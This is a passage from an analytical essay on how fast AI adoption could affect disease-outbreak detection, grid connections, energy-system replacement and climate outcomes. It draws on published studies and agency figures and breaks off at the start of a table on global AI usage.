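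These are large differences, but the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists. Every case also had a known diagnosis. With the first patients infected by a new virus, the system would be more useful if it could recognise that no existing diagnosis fits and alert someone. Microsoft next plans to test the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it has not announced a start date.

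Epic's sepsis tool, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their Knight Institute essay, shows why that step matters, because it did much worse in hospitals than in Epic's own tests. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) measured its performance across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool raised alerts in 18% of stays, but among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly. Epic later reworked the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

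Hundreds of hospitals were already using this tool because it came with their medical records software. Many of them had not tested whether it worked, and integration delay should include the time that testing takes.

The records software itself spread much more slowly. American hospitals began to build electronic health records in the 1960s and 1970s, yet only 9% of general hospitals had even a basic system in 2008. The next year Congress offered incentives that eventually came to more than $30 billion, with penalties for hospitals that did not adopt the records. By 2015 the share had risen to 84%, mainly because the government had begun to help pay.

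AI can now spread through that software. In surveys by the US government's health technology office, the share of hospitals using predictive AI built into their records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Most of these hospitals got the AI from their records supplier. The figures include tools that predict missed appointments or help with billing, so they are weak evidence that hospitals depend on AI for treatment, and even weaker evidence that they depend on it for dealing with outbreaks.

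There is much less data on AI use in public-health departments. Many American departments were still receiving COVID-19 test results by fax in 2020, and staff had to type them in. The incentives for electronic records had gone to hospitals and doctors, and few departments had the money to keep up. An AI that looks for unusual clusters of illness needs those results within hours, so a department may have to replace its data systems before AI is much use. If the history of health records is a guide, replacing them could take less than ten years with generous funding and several decades without it.

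### Clean air, respirators and wastewater

Some of the best protections don't depend on knowing what the pathogen is, so people can put them in place before an outbreak. They would work just as well against a virus designed with AI.

Clean indoor air is one. A standard model of airborne infection, named after William Wells and Richard Riley, gives the probability that a person in a room becomes infected:

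*P* = 1 − e^(−*Iqbt*/*Q*)

Here *I* is the number of infectious people in the room, *q* the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *b* the amount of air a person breathes per hour, *t* the time spent there and *Q* the supply of clean air. The model assumes the air is well mixed. If the risk is 10%, doubling the supply of clean air cuts it to about 5%, whether the virus is a coronavirus or an entirely new one.

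ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, and their ventilation equipment often lasts 15 or 20 years, so upgrading only when old equipment wears out would take about that long. Portable filters are much quicker to install, and a school could put one in every classroom within weeks. AI might make filters cheaper or run them more efficiently, but the main obstacle is that owners pay for equipment that mostly benefits visitors and staff.

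Respirators have a similar problem. In March 2020 the American stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, and officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year. The government had handed out tens of millions during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Reusable respirators last for years and would reduce the number needed, but before an emergency hospitals have to fit them to staff and train people to clean them.

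Wastewater monitoring shows how quickly a country can act after a disaster begins. Epidemiologists had tested sewage for polio for decades before the United States set up a national monitoring system in September 2020, nine months after the first reports from Wuhan. Routine tests mostly check for pathogens on a list. To find an unknown one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, and AI can help pick out unfamiliar fragments that are becoming more common. A city could start doing this within months, but it is harder to keep funding it through ten years without a pandemic.

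## How soon could AI help replace the energy system?

Cutting emissions depends less on new inventions than stopping an unknown virus does, because solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear reactors, heat pumps and electric cars are already on sale. The slow part is replacing the power stations, grids, factories, vehicles and buildings already in use. AI has begun to shorten some of the engineering studies that new power stations need. Its larger effect would come from making clean equipment so cheap that owners scrap their old equipment early, which would probably happen gradually over the 2030s and 2040s.

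### How long equipment lasts

| Equipment | Typical life (years) | Share of today's stock still in use after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 15 to 20 | None |
| Gas boiler | 15 to 20 | None |
| Gas power station | 30 to 40 | 33 to 50% |
| Steelworks with blast furnaces | About 40 | 50% |
| Coal power station | 40 to 50 | 50 to 60% |
| Building | 50 to 100 | 60 to 80% |

The last column assumes that ages are evenly spread and that nothing closes early. For example, if a country's power stations last 40 years, one fortieth of them retire each year. If every replacement is clean from today, half the old stations are still running after 20 years and the last one closes after 40.

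Emissions fall in a straight line over those 40 years. If the stations emit an amount *E* this year, they will emit 20*E* before the last one closes, three quarters of it in the first 20 years. Each year that owners keep replacing old stations with similar ones adds another *E*, so a ten-year delay raises the total by half, from 20*E* to 30*E*.

In practice, the ages of power stations are not evenly spread. The average American coal station is more than 40 years old, while the average Chinese one is about 15 and could run into the 2050s.

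Sales figures can make the change look further along than it is. In 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, but electric cars made up only about 4% of those on the road. Owners of some equipment also have a chance to switch before it wears out. A steel company has to reline a blast furnace every 15 to 20 years, at great expense, and a company that does so in 2027 has a strong reason to keep burning coal into the 2040s. Buildings last longest, but their owners can insulate them and change the heating without knocking them down.

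### When it pays to scrap a working plant

An owner who cares only about money will close a working plant early when:

full cost of a new plant < running cost of the old one

The full cost of a unit of electricity from a new plant includes construction, interest, the grid connection and any batteries or backup the plant needs to do the same job as the old one. The running cost of a unit from the old plant includes fuel, staff, repairs and any carbon tax. It excludes what the owner paid to build the plant, because closing it won't recover that money. Clean power therefore has to be much cheaper to replace an existing coal plant than to undercut a new one.

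Suppose a coal station costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run, and solar panels with enough batteries to replace it cost $50. If the cost of the solar panels and batteries falls by 6% a year, switching would save the owner money after about six years. If AI helped researchers and factories double that rate to 12%, the wait would be less than three years. A carbon tax that added $10 to the coal station's running cost would cut the wait to under two years without any help from AI.

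Closing plants early reduces emissions more than proportionally, because the youngest plants would otherwise have run longest. In the 40-year example, closing every plant at age 20 cuts the remaining emissions from 20*E* to 5*E*.

Owners do not always close a coal plant when new wind or solar power would cost less than running it. Energy Innovation, an American research group, found in 2023 that 99% of the 210 coal plants it studied cost more to run than new wind or solar power would cost in total, after subsidies. Many of them are still open. Wind and solar power without storage cannot replace a coal plant on a still night, and a regulated utility may be earning a guaranteed return on a plant it has not finished paying for. Governments also sometimes keep plants open. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered a coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before it was due to close.

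Policy can also speed up the replacement of energy sources. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal station in 2024, after a carbon price made coal expensive to burn.

### Emissions from equipment that already exists

In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and other equipment would emit if owners ran them as they had in the past. They multiplied the yearly emissions of the equipment by the years it had left, given its age. The total was 658 billion tonnes, about 18 times the world's annual fossil-fuel emissions at the time. Equipment in China accounted for 41% of the total. Power stations that companies had proposed or begun to build would add 188 billion tonnes.

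The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave almost the same central figures in 2022: 660 billion tonnes from existing equipment, or 850 billion including planned power stations. That existing equipment now has fewer years left to run, but companies have also built more. China began building nearly 95 gigawatts (GW) of coal power in 2024, the most since 2015. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) If those stations ran half the time for 40 years, they would emit about 14 billion tonnes.

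Estimates of these emissions are less certain than the common term "locked in" suggests. Tong and colleagues' range ran from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long equipment lasts and how heavily people use it, and AI could change both. The resulting warming also depends on how the climate responds.

### Waiting for a grid connection

A new power station needs a connection to the grid, and in many countries the wait for one has become a major cause of delay. In most of the United States the process has five steps:

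1. Application. The developer pays a deposit, supplies technical data and shows that it controls a site.
2. Study. Engineers model how the new plant would change the flow of power and look for lines and transformers that it would overload. They usually study a group of applicants together.
3. Upgrades. The grid operator lists the reinforcements needed and each developer's share of the cost. Developers who find their share too high drop out, and the operator may then have to repeat the study for the rest.
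4. Agreement. The developer and the grid company sign a contract.
5. Construction. The grid company builds the upgrades and the developer builds the plant.

At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting to connect to the US grid, according to the American Public Power Association's account of data that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in July 2026. That is more than the capacity of all existing US power stations, though it is 10% less than a year earlier and down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. After applying, developers typically waited well over three years for a connection agreement and more than five for the plant to start running.

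By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity that developers had applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating, and 75% had been withdrawn. The queue did not cause all of the withdrawals. Developers often cannot find out what a connection will cost until they apply, so they file speculative applications, which slow down serious ones.

The wait may now be getting shorter. Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from Interconnection.fyi, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's data partner. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (2026) had found no strong evidence of faster connections as of June, but it relied partly on the laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025), whose data end in 2024. Half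 a year of better figures is encouraging, though the median can also change with the mix of plants that happen to finish in any six months.

Great Britain had an even longer grid connection queue for its size. It grew tenfold in five years to more than 700 GW, according to the national system operator, NESO (2025). NESO's *Connections Reform Results* puts the old queue at four times what the country needed by 2030, and some projects that were ready to build were waiting up to ten years. NESO reordered the queue after assessing about 3,000 applications, giving priority to projects that were both ready and needed. By June 2026 it had made offers to more than 60% of the projects required for 2030 (NESO, 2026).

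Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, calculates from NESO's figures that 283 GW kept a place in the queue. A change of rules therefore removed more than half of the queue without any advance in AI, but it did not add any power lines. Megaproject's *Over 200 ‘protected’ energy projects face grid connection delays* reports that over 200 projects with protected connection dates still face delays, and that the grid companies warned that following the new method strictly would force them to offer some dates that had already passed.

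### Faster applications and studies

The best evidence that software can speed up grid connections comes from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. Its SUGAR software builds models of the grid, finds the lines that new plants would overload and suggests remedies. *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026), a filing to federal regulators, reports that MISO completed the first phase of one group's studies in a record 54 days. Studies in some earlier rounds took more than a year. MISO calls SUGAR "advanced analytical technology" rather than AI, so more capable AI should be able to do at least as much.

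Tests of accuracy have also gone well. In *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation*, Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told grid operators that MISO had used SUGAR to reproduce in 10 days a manual study that had taken nearly two years, with largely similar results. Westphal reports in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* that SUGAR found more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software had identified. Engineers can repeat such comparisons as often as they like without risking a blackout, which is one reason integration delay may be short for this task.

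Faster first-phase studies have not yet cleared MISO's backlog. Campbell and colleagues report that MISO recently announced further delays for its 2021, 2022 and 2023 groups. When a shortage of grid capacity makes a connection too expensive and the developer withdraws, the operator may have to redo its calculations, and doing them faster does not relieve the shortage.

Other operators are less far along. PJM, which serves 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project to pick out sections of application documents that need a closer look (PJM, 2026). It expects the tool to reduce study times and will evaluate its effect during the current round of studies, which should take one to two years (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026). The Southwest Power Pool, which covers 14 states, is working with Hitachi toward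 a target of cutting study analysis time by 80%, according to the American Public Power Association.

The Southwest Power Pool had already cleared its backlog by September 2025, after studying 340 GW of proposed plants, six times its peak demand (SPP (2025) counted 1,652 projects). Campbell and colleagues credit both a more efficient process and automation. Texas, with 453 GW of active requests, has no study backlog either. Its grid operator connects plants after fewer upgrades and tells them to produce less when the lines are full.

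If AI halved the time between application and agreement, a total wait of five years would fall to roughly three and a half. The gain could be larger if faster, more predictable studies discouraged speculative applications, since fewer applicants would withdraw and fewer studies would have to be repeated.

### Permits, transformers and lines

The rest of the wait is harder for AI to shorten. PJM has signed agreements with 51 GW of projects, but state permitting and equipment shortages have stalled or slowed many of them. Nationally, more than 40% of capacity with signed agreements is later withdrawn. Campbell and colleagues conclude that equipment, grid upgrades and local permits now delay projects as much as the connection process does.

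A large power transformer can take two to four years to arrive. AI might help a factory schedule its work, but the manufacturer still needs special steel, skilled workers and perhaps a new production line. The grid operator MISO expects major new transmission lines to take six to ten years from planning to operation. AI could compare thousands of routes and draft an environmental assessment in a day, but it cannot consent on a landowner's behalf, and opponents of a line can also use AI to write their objections.

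Some projects can avoid waiting for new lines. Campbell and colleagues report that California's grid operator has made room for about 21 GW of extra plants by installing automatic systems that cut output or take other action when something fails. Developers can also build at a retiring power station and reuse its connection. AI could free more capacity on existing lines by predicting how much power each can safely carry, which changes with the temperature and the wind. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that such methods could free up to 175 GW worldwide. An advanced AI that started an industrial boom might also speed up the factories.

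Grid operators will accept these methods only if they trust the software. They will probably adopt AI for planning years before they let it control the grid without supervision, because a mistake in a study wastes time and money, but a wrong estimate of how much power a line can carry could cause a blackout.

### AI's electricity use and its savings

AI also adds to energy demand. According to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, the IEA's 2025 report projected that data centres would more than double their electricity use by 2030, to about as much as Japan uses, with the United States and China accounting for almost 80% of the growth. The IEA's 2026 update, summarised in its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, barely changed the forecast, putting data centre use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world electricity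 demand.

These forecasts combine large changes in opposite directions. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but making videos or running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

Researchers claim that AI could cut emissions by more than it produces. The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the electricity sector. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by then. A ninth of the lower figure would be enough to offset the emissions from data centres.

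But food accounts for 3 billion tonnes of the upper figure, which is more than half. That saving assumes that AI helps make meat and dairy substitutes good and cheap enough to replace up to half of the meat and dairy people eat. Better management of renewable power contributes about 1.8 billion tonnes and changes in transport about 0.6 billion. The IEA's 2025 estimate, which covers existing uses of AI in energy, was much lower, about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. On that estimate, the energy sector would have to achieve a quarter of the potential savings to offset the data centres' emissions.

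Both estimates of savings depend on adoption. According to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, Stern and colleagues' conclusion applies if people use AI effectively in the areas that matter most. The IEA likewise says that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of what the world's consumers use, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. The biggest barrier in its survey of energy companies was a lack of digital skills. Scattered data and worries about cyberattacks also held them back. Companies are already building the data centres, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is not adopting AI fast enough to keep up with them.

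Faster economic growth from AI could cancel much of the energy saving. The IEA calculates that this extra growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, about as much as the 3% that AI might save. It also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than this growth would.

AI demand is already influencing what companies build. Gas makes up about half of the capacity in PJM's current round of applications. Across the United States, gas capacity in connection queues rose from 247 GW to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, by Interconnection.fyi's count. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generators by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection. If 20 GW ran 60% of the time for 30 years, it would emit about 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would add little to Tong and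 colleagues' 658 billion tonnes, but it would come from new equipment with decades of use ahead.

Data centres can also bring forward investment in clean power. Their owners can pay more than most customers for a reliable supply, and the IEA finds that some nuclear companies and energy start-ups have gained value because of AI. If the extra money funds the first, expensive reactors or long-lasting batteries of a new type, later ones could cost less.

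### Solar power, batteries and China

Solar power is the best evidence against a fixed, slow pace of adoption. Fink and colleagues estimated for WIPO that it had an average adoption lag of 56 years, one of the longest in their data. Yet annual installations worldwide grew from one gigawatt in 2004 to about 600 GW in 2024. Panel prices have fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of total production, so ten doublings cut them by almost 90%. Lower prices increase sales, which lowers prices further, and each fall brings more old power stations closer to the point where closing them saves money.

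Batteries have followed a similar path, with prices down by more than 90% since 2010. California had less than 1 GW of battery storage in 2019 and more than 15 GW by 2025, despite long waits to connect to the grid. Factories make solar panels and batteries in huge numbers, so engineers can test an improvement and put it into production within months. AI could speed up that cycle much more easily than the construction of a nuclear reactor, which takes years and gives engineers few chances to learn from mistakes.

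Small solar systems can also bypass the grid. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 GW of panels, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its power stations. Households and factories put many of them on their roofs because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable, and they could do this without a national plan or new transmission lines.

China has shown how fast a determined government can expand wind and solar power. In 2020 it set a target of 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and it reached the target in July 2024. In May 2025, developers installed 93 GW of solar capacity as they rushed to finish before a change in the pricing rules. State banks, large factories and quick permits made this possible, and advanced AI played little part.

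Despite fast construction, China has not yet closed many coal stations, because much of the new power has met rising demand. But a coal station can emit less without closing. Once a solar farm is built, its power costs almost nothing to produce, so a grid operator can use it first and run the coal station only when the sun is down or demand is high. Halving a station's running hours saves as much carbon dioxide as halving the years it has left. Better forecasts of weather and demand could help operators do this now, with existing power stations.

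## How much warming can faster decarbonisation no longer prevent?

Human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.37°C by 2025, and cutting emissions faster cannot undo that. But past emissions commit the planet to very little further warming. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the temperature would probably stay roughly level for decades. Most of the warming still to come therefore depends on future emissions, including those from existing equipment. Sea level will still keep rising for centuries, however quickly emissions fall.

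### Three meanings of "committed warming"

The zero-emissions commitment is the change in temperature after net carbon dioxide emissions stop. The central estimate is close to zero.

The constant-composition commitment is the further warming that would happen if the amounts of greenhouse gases and particles in the air stayed the same. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that holding them at their levels in 2000 would still warm the world by about 0.1°C a decade for two decades. Many people wrongly concluded that past emissions had made this warming inevitable. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* that most of it would come from the new emissions needed to keep the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant. Oceans and plants absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, so the amount in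 the air would fall if emissions stopped.

The emissions commitment is the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners keep running it as usual. Tong and colleagues estimate it at 658 billion tonnes, which would add about 0.3°C of warming, though owners could still avoid some of it.

Decades of large further warming are not inevitable, because the climate would respond quickly if emissions ended. But societies are slow to end them.

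### Why the temperature would level off

Two slow processes work against each other once emissions stop. The ocean has been absorbing heat, which holds down the temperature at the surface. As the water warms, it takes up less heat, so the surface warms too. Meanwhile, oceans and plants keep removing carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the surface. In simplified form:

change in temperature = (ε × fall in ocean heat uptake − fall in carbon dioxide's heating effect) ÷ λ

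Both falls are in watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space per degree of warming, and ε adjusts for how strongly ocean heat uptake affects surface temperature.

Suppose carbon dioxide fell from today's 426 parts per million to 386. Its heating effect would drop by about 0.5 watts per square metre. If ocean heat uptake also fell by 0.5 and ε were 1, the temperature would not change. If ε were 1.4 and λ were 1.2, the world would warm by about 0.17°C. Uncertainty about ε is a large part of why scientists cannot estimate the commitment precisely.

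MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models, each simulating a world in which people emitted about 3,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a third more than the real total so far, and then stopped. About 50 years after emissions stopped, the temperature had changed by between −0.36°C and +0.29°C, with an average of −0.07°C. In some models, warming continued for centuries. In an earlier simulation, the temperature fell for some decades and then rose again, ending about 0.5°C higher after a thousand years.

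The experiment covered only carbon dioxide. If all human emissions stopped, the particles that now reflect sunlight would wash out of the air within weeks, causing some warming. Methane would break down over the following decades, causing some cooling.

Later assessments have kept the central estimate of the commitment near zero. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that the commitment was likely to be less than 0.3°C of warming or cooling for at least several decades. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, treat it as zero in their main estimate of how much carbon dioxide people can still emit. But they warn that, given uncertainty about the commitment and other factors, they cannot rule out that the world is already committed to passing the lower temperature limits.

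### Why 1.5°C is now out of reach

Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming is increasing by 0.27°C a decade (range 0.2 to 0.4°C) and will reach 1.5°C around 2030. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers it "imminent and unavoidable" that warming will exceed that level. Even in UNEP's lowest remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century before declining. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but countries' pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

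UNEP calls exceeding 1.5°C "unavoidable" because its scenarios include limits on how fast societies can realistically cut emissions. If emissions stopped today, warming would probably stay below 1.5°C, since the zero-emissions commitment is close to zero. Advanced AI might loosen some of the practical limits, but it would have to do so almost immediately. Forster and colleagues calculate that, for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, people could emit only 130 billion tonnes more CO2 from the start of 2026, about three years' worth at present rates.

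UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* gives the previous year's figures as up to 2.8°C and 2.3 to 2.5°C. Changes in method alone accounted for 0.1°C of the revision in 2025, so small differences between years are a poor measure of progress. The longer trend is clearer, since the world was heading for around 4°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement a decade ago, according to the newspaper Dawn.

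### The cost of ten years' delay

Warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. Forster and colleagues use a central figure of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, and the IPCC's likely range is about 0.27 to 0.63°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, each decade of emissions therefore adds 0.18°C.

Emissions are now slightly higher. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. Although emissions from fossil fuels are falling by 0.4%, those from deforestation and other changes in land use are rising. Ten years at this rate would add:

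433 billion tonnes × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 0.19°C

With the IPCC's range for warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, the result is 0.12 to 0.27°C. The per-tonne range has narrowed only a little since 2013. *Young People's Burden* (2016) gives the 2013 range as 0.8 to 2.5°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this equals 0.22 to 0.68°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

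The world is warming faster than 0.19°C a decade because people also emit methane and other greenhouse gases, and because cleaner air reflects less sunlight.

A ten-year delay in AI adoption would add the full 0.19°C of warming only if it postponed the start of falling emissions by ten years and emissions stayed flat in the meantime. Present estimates of how much AI could cut emissions imply a much smaller effect. Stern and colleagues' estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year comes to 32 to 54 billion tonnes over a decade, or about 0.01 to 0.02°C if all of it were carbon dioxide. The International Energy Agency's lower estimate implies less than 0.01°C. Delaying an AI that would make clean equipment cheap enough to replace fossil fuels would add closer to 0.19°C.

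### What continues after the temperature levels off

Sea level responds slowly to warming because heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean and expand the water there, and because ice sheets take centuries or longer to adjust. Forster and colleagues report that sea level rose about 23 centimetres between 1901 and 2025. Over the past 20 years, sea level rose an average of 3.7 millimetres a year, more than twice the rate between 1976 and 1995.

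In the IPCC's 2021 projections, emissions affect sea level much more by 2300 than by 2100. If warming stays a little below 2°C, seas are likely to rise above their 1995–2014 average by 0.3 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 0.3 to 3.1 metres by 2300. With very high emissions and more than 4°C of warming by 2100, the ranges are 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 and 1.7 to 6.8 metres by 2300. The IPCC could not rule out a rise of 16 metres by 2300 with very high emissions if tall ice cliffs in Antarctica collapse.

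Matthias Mengel and colleagues estimated in 2018 that each five-year delay in peak carbon dioxide emissions would add about 20 centimetres to sea level in 2300. Even a rise of 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

The ocean has also become more acidic by absorbing carbon dioxide. Surface water would slowly recover as carbon dioxide in the air fell, but acidified deep water would take many centuries.

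Extinction is permanent, even if temperatures later fall. In a 2024 review of 485 studies, Mark Urban estimated that climate change would threaten about 5% of species with extinction at 2.7°C of warming, compared with about 2% at 1.5°C. Some of these species might survive for decades after their habitat becomes unsuitable, so extinctions could continue long after warming stops.

### Tipping points

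A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Beyond some temperature, most of the ice would eventually disappear even without further warming.

David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022. The table gives some of their estimates of how much warming might trigger each change and how long the change might take.

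| Change | Central threshold | Possible range | Time to unfold (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die-off of warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0 to 2.0°C | About 10 |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8 to 3.0°C | 1,000 to 15,000 |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0 to 3.0°C | 500 to 13,000 |
| Collapse of deep mixing in the subpolar gyre | 1.8°C | 1.1 to 3.8°C | 5 to 50 |
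| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0 to 6.0°C | 50 to 200 |
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4 to 8.0°C | 15 to 300 |

These ranges are so wide that the world may already have passed some thresholds and still be far from others. Scientists have never measured one of these ice sheets or ocean currents collapsing, so they estimate the thresholds from models and traces of ancient climates.

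The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, is the most disputed case. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from ocean temperature records that it would collapse around the middle of this century. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that it weakened but did not stop in any of 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. The models may overstate how stable the circulation is. But the Ditlevsens' date is also weakly supported, because it relies on about 150 years of surface temperatures, which measure the circulation only indirectly.

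If a change is slow, people may still be able to prevent it after the world has passed the threshold. In 2023 Nils Bochow and colleagues found in simulations that Greenland could avoid losing most of its ice if the temperature fell far enough within a few centuries. Coral reefs do not have that much time. Dawn reports that 1.5°C of warming would destroy at least 70% of them and 2°C would destroy 99%.

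### Removing carbon dioxide

People could lower the temperature by removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, each 0.1°C of cooling would require removing about 220 billion tonnes. UNEP's lowest scenario depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

The Global Carbon Project reports that new methods of removing carbon dioxide, such as machines that filter it from the air, offset less than 30 minutes of fossil-fuel emissions each year. That is at most about 2 million tonnes. Removing 320 billion tonnes over 50 years would take 6.4 billion tonnes a year, about 3,000 times as much. New forests remove around 2 billion tonnes a year, but permanent deforestation releases about twice that.

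AI could help chemists find materials that capture carbon dioxide with less energy, but the laws of physics require at least 120 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne of the gas from today's air. At that minimum, removing enough to cool the world by 0.1°C would take about 27,000 terawatt-hours, close to the world's annual electricity generation. Present machines use more than ten times the minimum, much of it as heat. Their operators also need places to store the gas and a government or company willing to pay for a benefit that the whole world shares.

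An AI-driven boom in clean energy could make large-scale carbon removal affordable, but the removal would probably still take decades. Free Press Journal's *World set to breach 1.5C warming limit but route back remains open* reports UNEP's view that removal can credibly return warming to below 1.5°C only if the peak stays well below 2°C. Forster and colleagues also caution that, if the overshoot is large, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide may not fully cancel the warming from emitting a tonne.

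### Reflecting sunlight

Aircraft could cool the planet much sooner by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 15 million tonnes there and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for about a year. By most estimates, a lasting 1°C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes and cost around $20 billion each year. Existing aircraft cannot carry large loads to the best altitude, about 20 kilometres, so engineers would need several years to build a suitable fleet. AI could speed up the design and improve forecasts of side effects.

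The droplets fall out of the air within a year or two, so the spraying would have to continue for as long as people wanted to mask the warming. If it stopped suddenly, most of the masked warming would return within a decade or two, giving people and wildlife far less time to adapt. Spraying could also change rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and it would not stop the ocean from becoming more acidic.

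A single large country could afford to do the spraying needed to cool the planet, which makes political agreement harder to obtain than the technology. No treaty sets out who may decide how cool the world should be. Governments failed to agree on a resolution on it at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and again in 2024. Harvard University cancelled a small outdoor experiment in 2024 after years of opposition, and Tennessee and Florida have since banned the practice. A more capable AI might predict which regions would lose rain, but their governments could still object. A rival country might also blame the spraying for a drought that would have happened anyway.

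### Severe harm and global catastrophe

The evidence for severe harm is strong. Dawn reports that the share of people exposed to extreme heat would be more than twice as high at 2°C of warming as at 1.5°C. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that climate change would cause about 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1°C, or 9 million if rapid emissions cuts held it to 2.4°C. Even the lower figure exceeds the officially reported deaths from COVID-19, although the climate deaths would be spread over decades. The estimates include only temperature-related deaths, mainly from heat, and leave out deaths from floods, hunger and war, but people may adapt better than the model assumes.

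There is much less evidence about a global catastrophe, meaning a collapse of food supplies or social order across much of the world. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies, but the same emissions could produce about 3.4°C if the climate's response to carbon dioxide is at the top of the IPCC's likely range. A 2021 analysis for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation combined with 2.5°C of warming could more than halve the land suitable for growing wheat or maize.

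Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers have neglected such extreme outcomes, particularly how damage in one region might spread to others. This neglect is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't make them likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. His estimate excludes even a famine that killed hundreds of millions of people, if civilisation recovered.

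## What happens where AI arrives late?

In the second quarter of 2026, about 29% of working-age people in rich countries used AI, compared with 16% in the rest of the world. If the gap is similar among health ministries, utilities and armed forces, some countries will get AI's protections years after others do. A late start probably matters most for outbreaks, because many new diseases appear in places with few laboratories. For climate change, much of the benefit could reach late adopters through cheaper equipment, even if their own utilities don't use AI. For nuclear weapons, the gap in AI between two rivals may matter more than how advanced either of them is.

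### How unevenly people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The first three rows below come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from Nam (2026), *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. "Global North" means advanced economies and "Global South" means emerging ones.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
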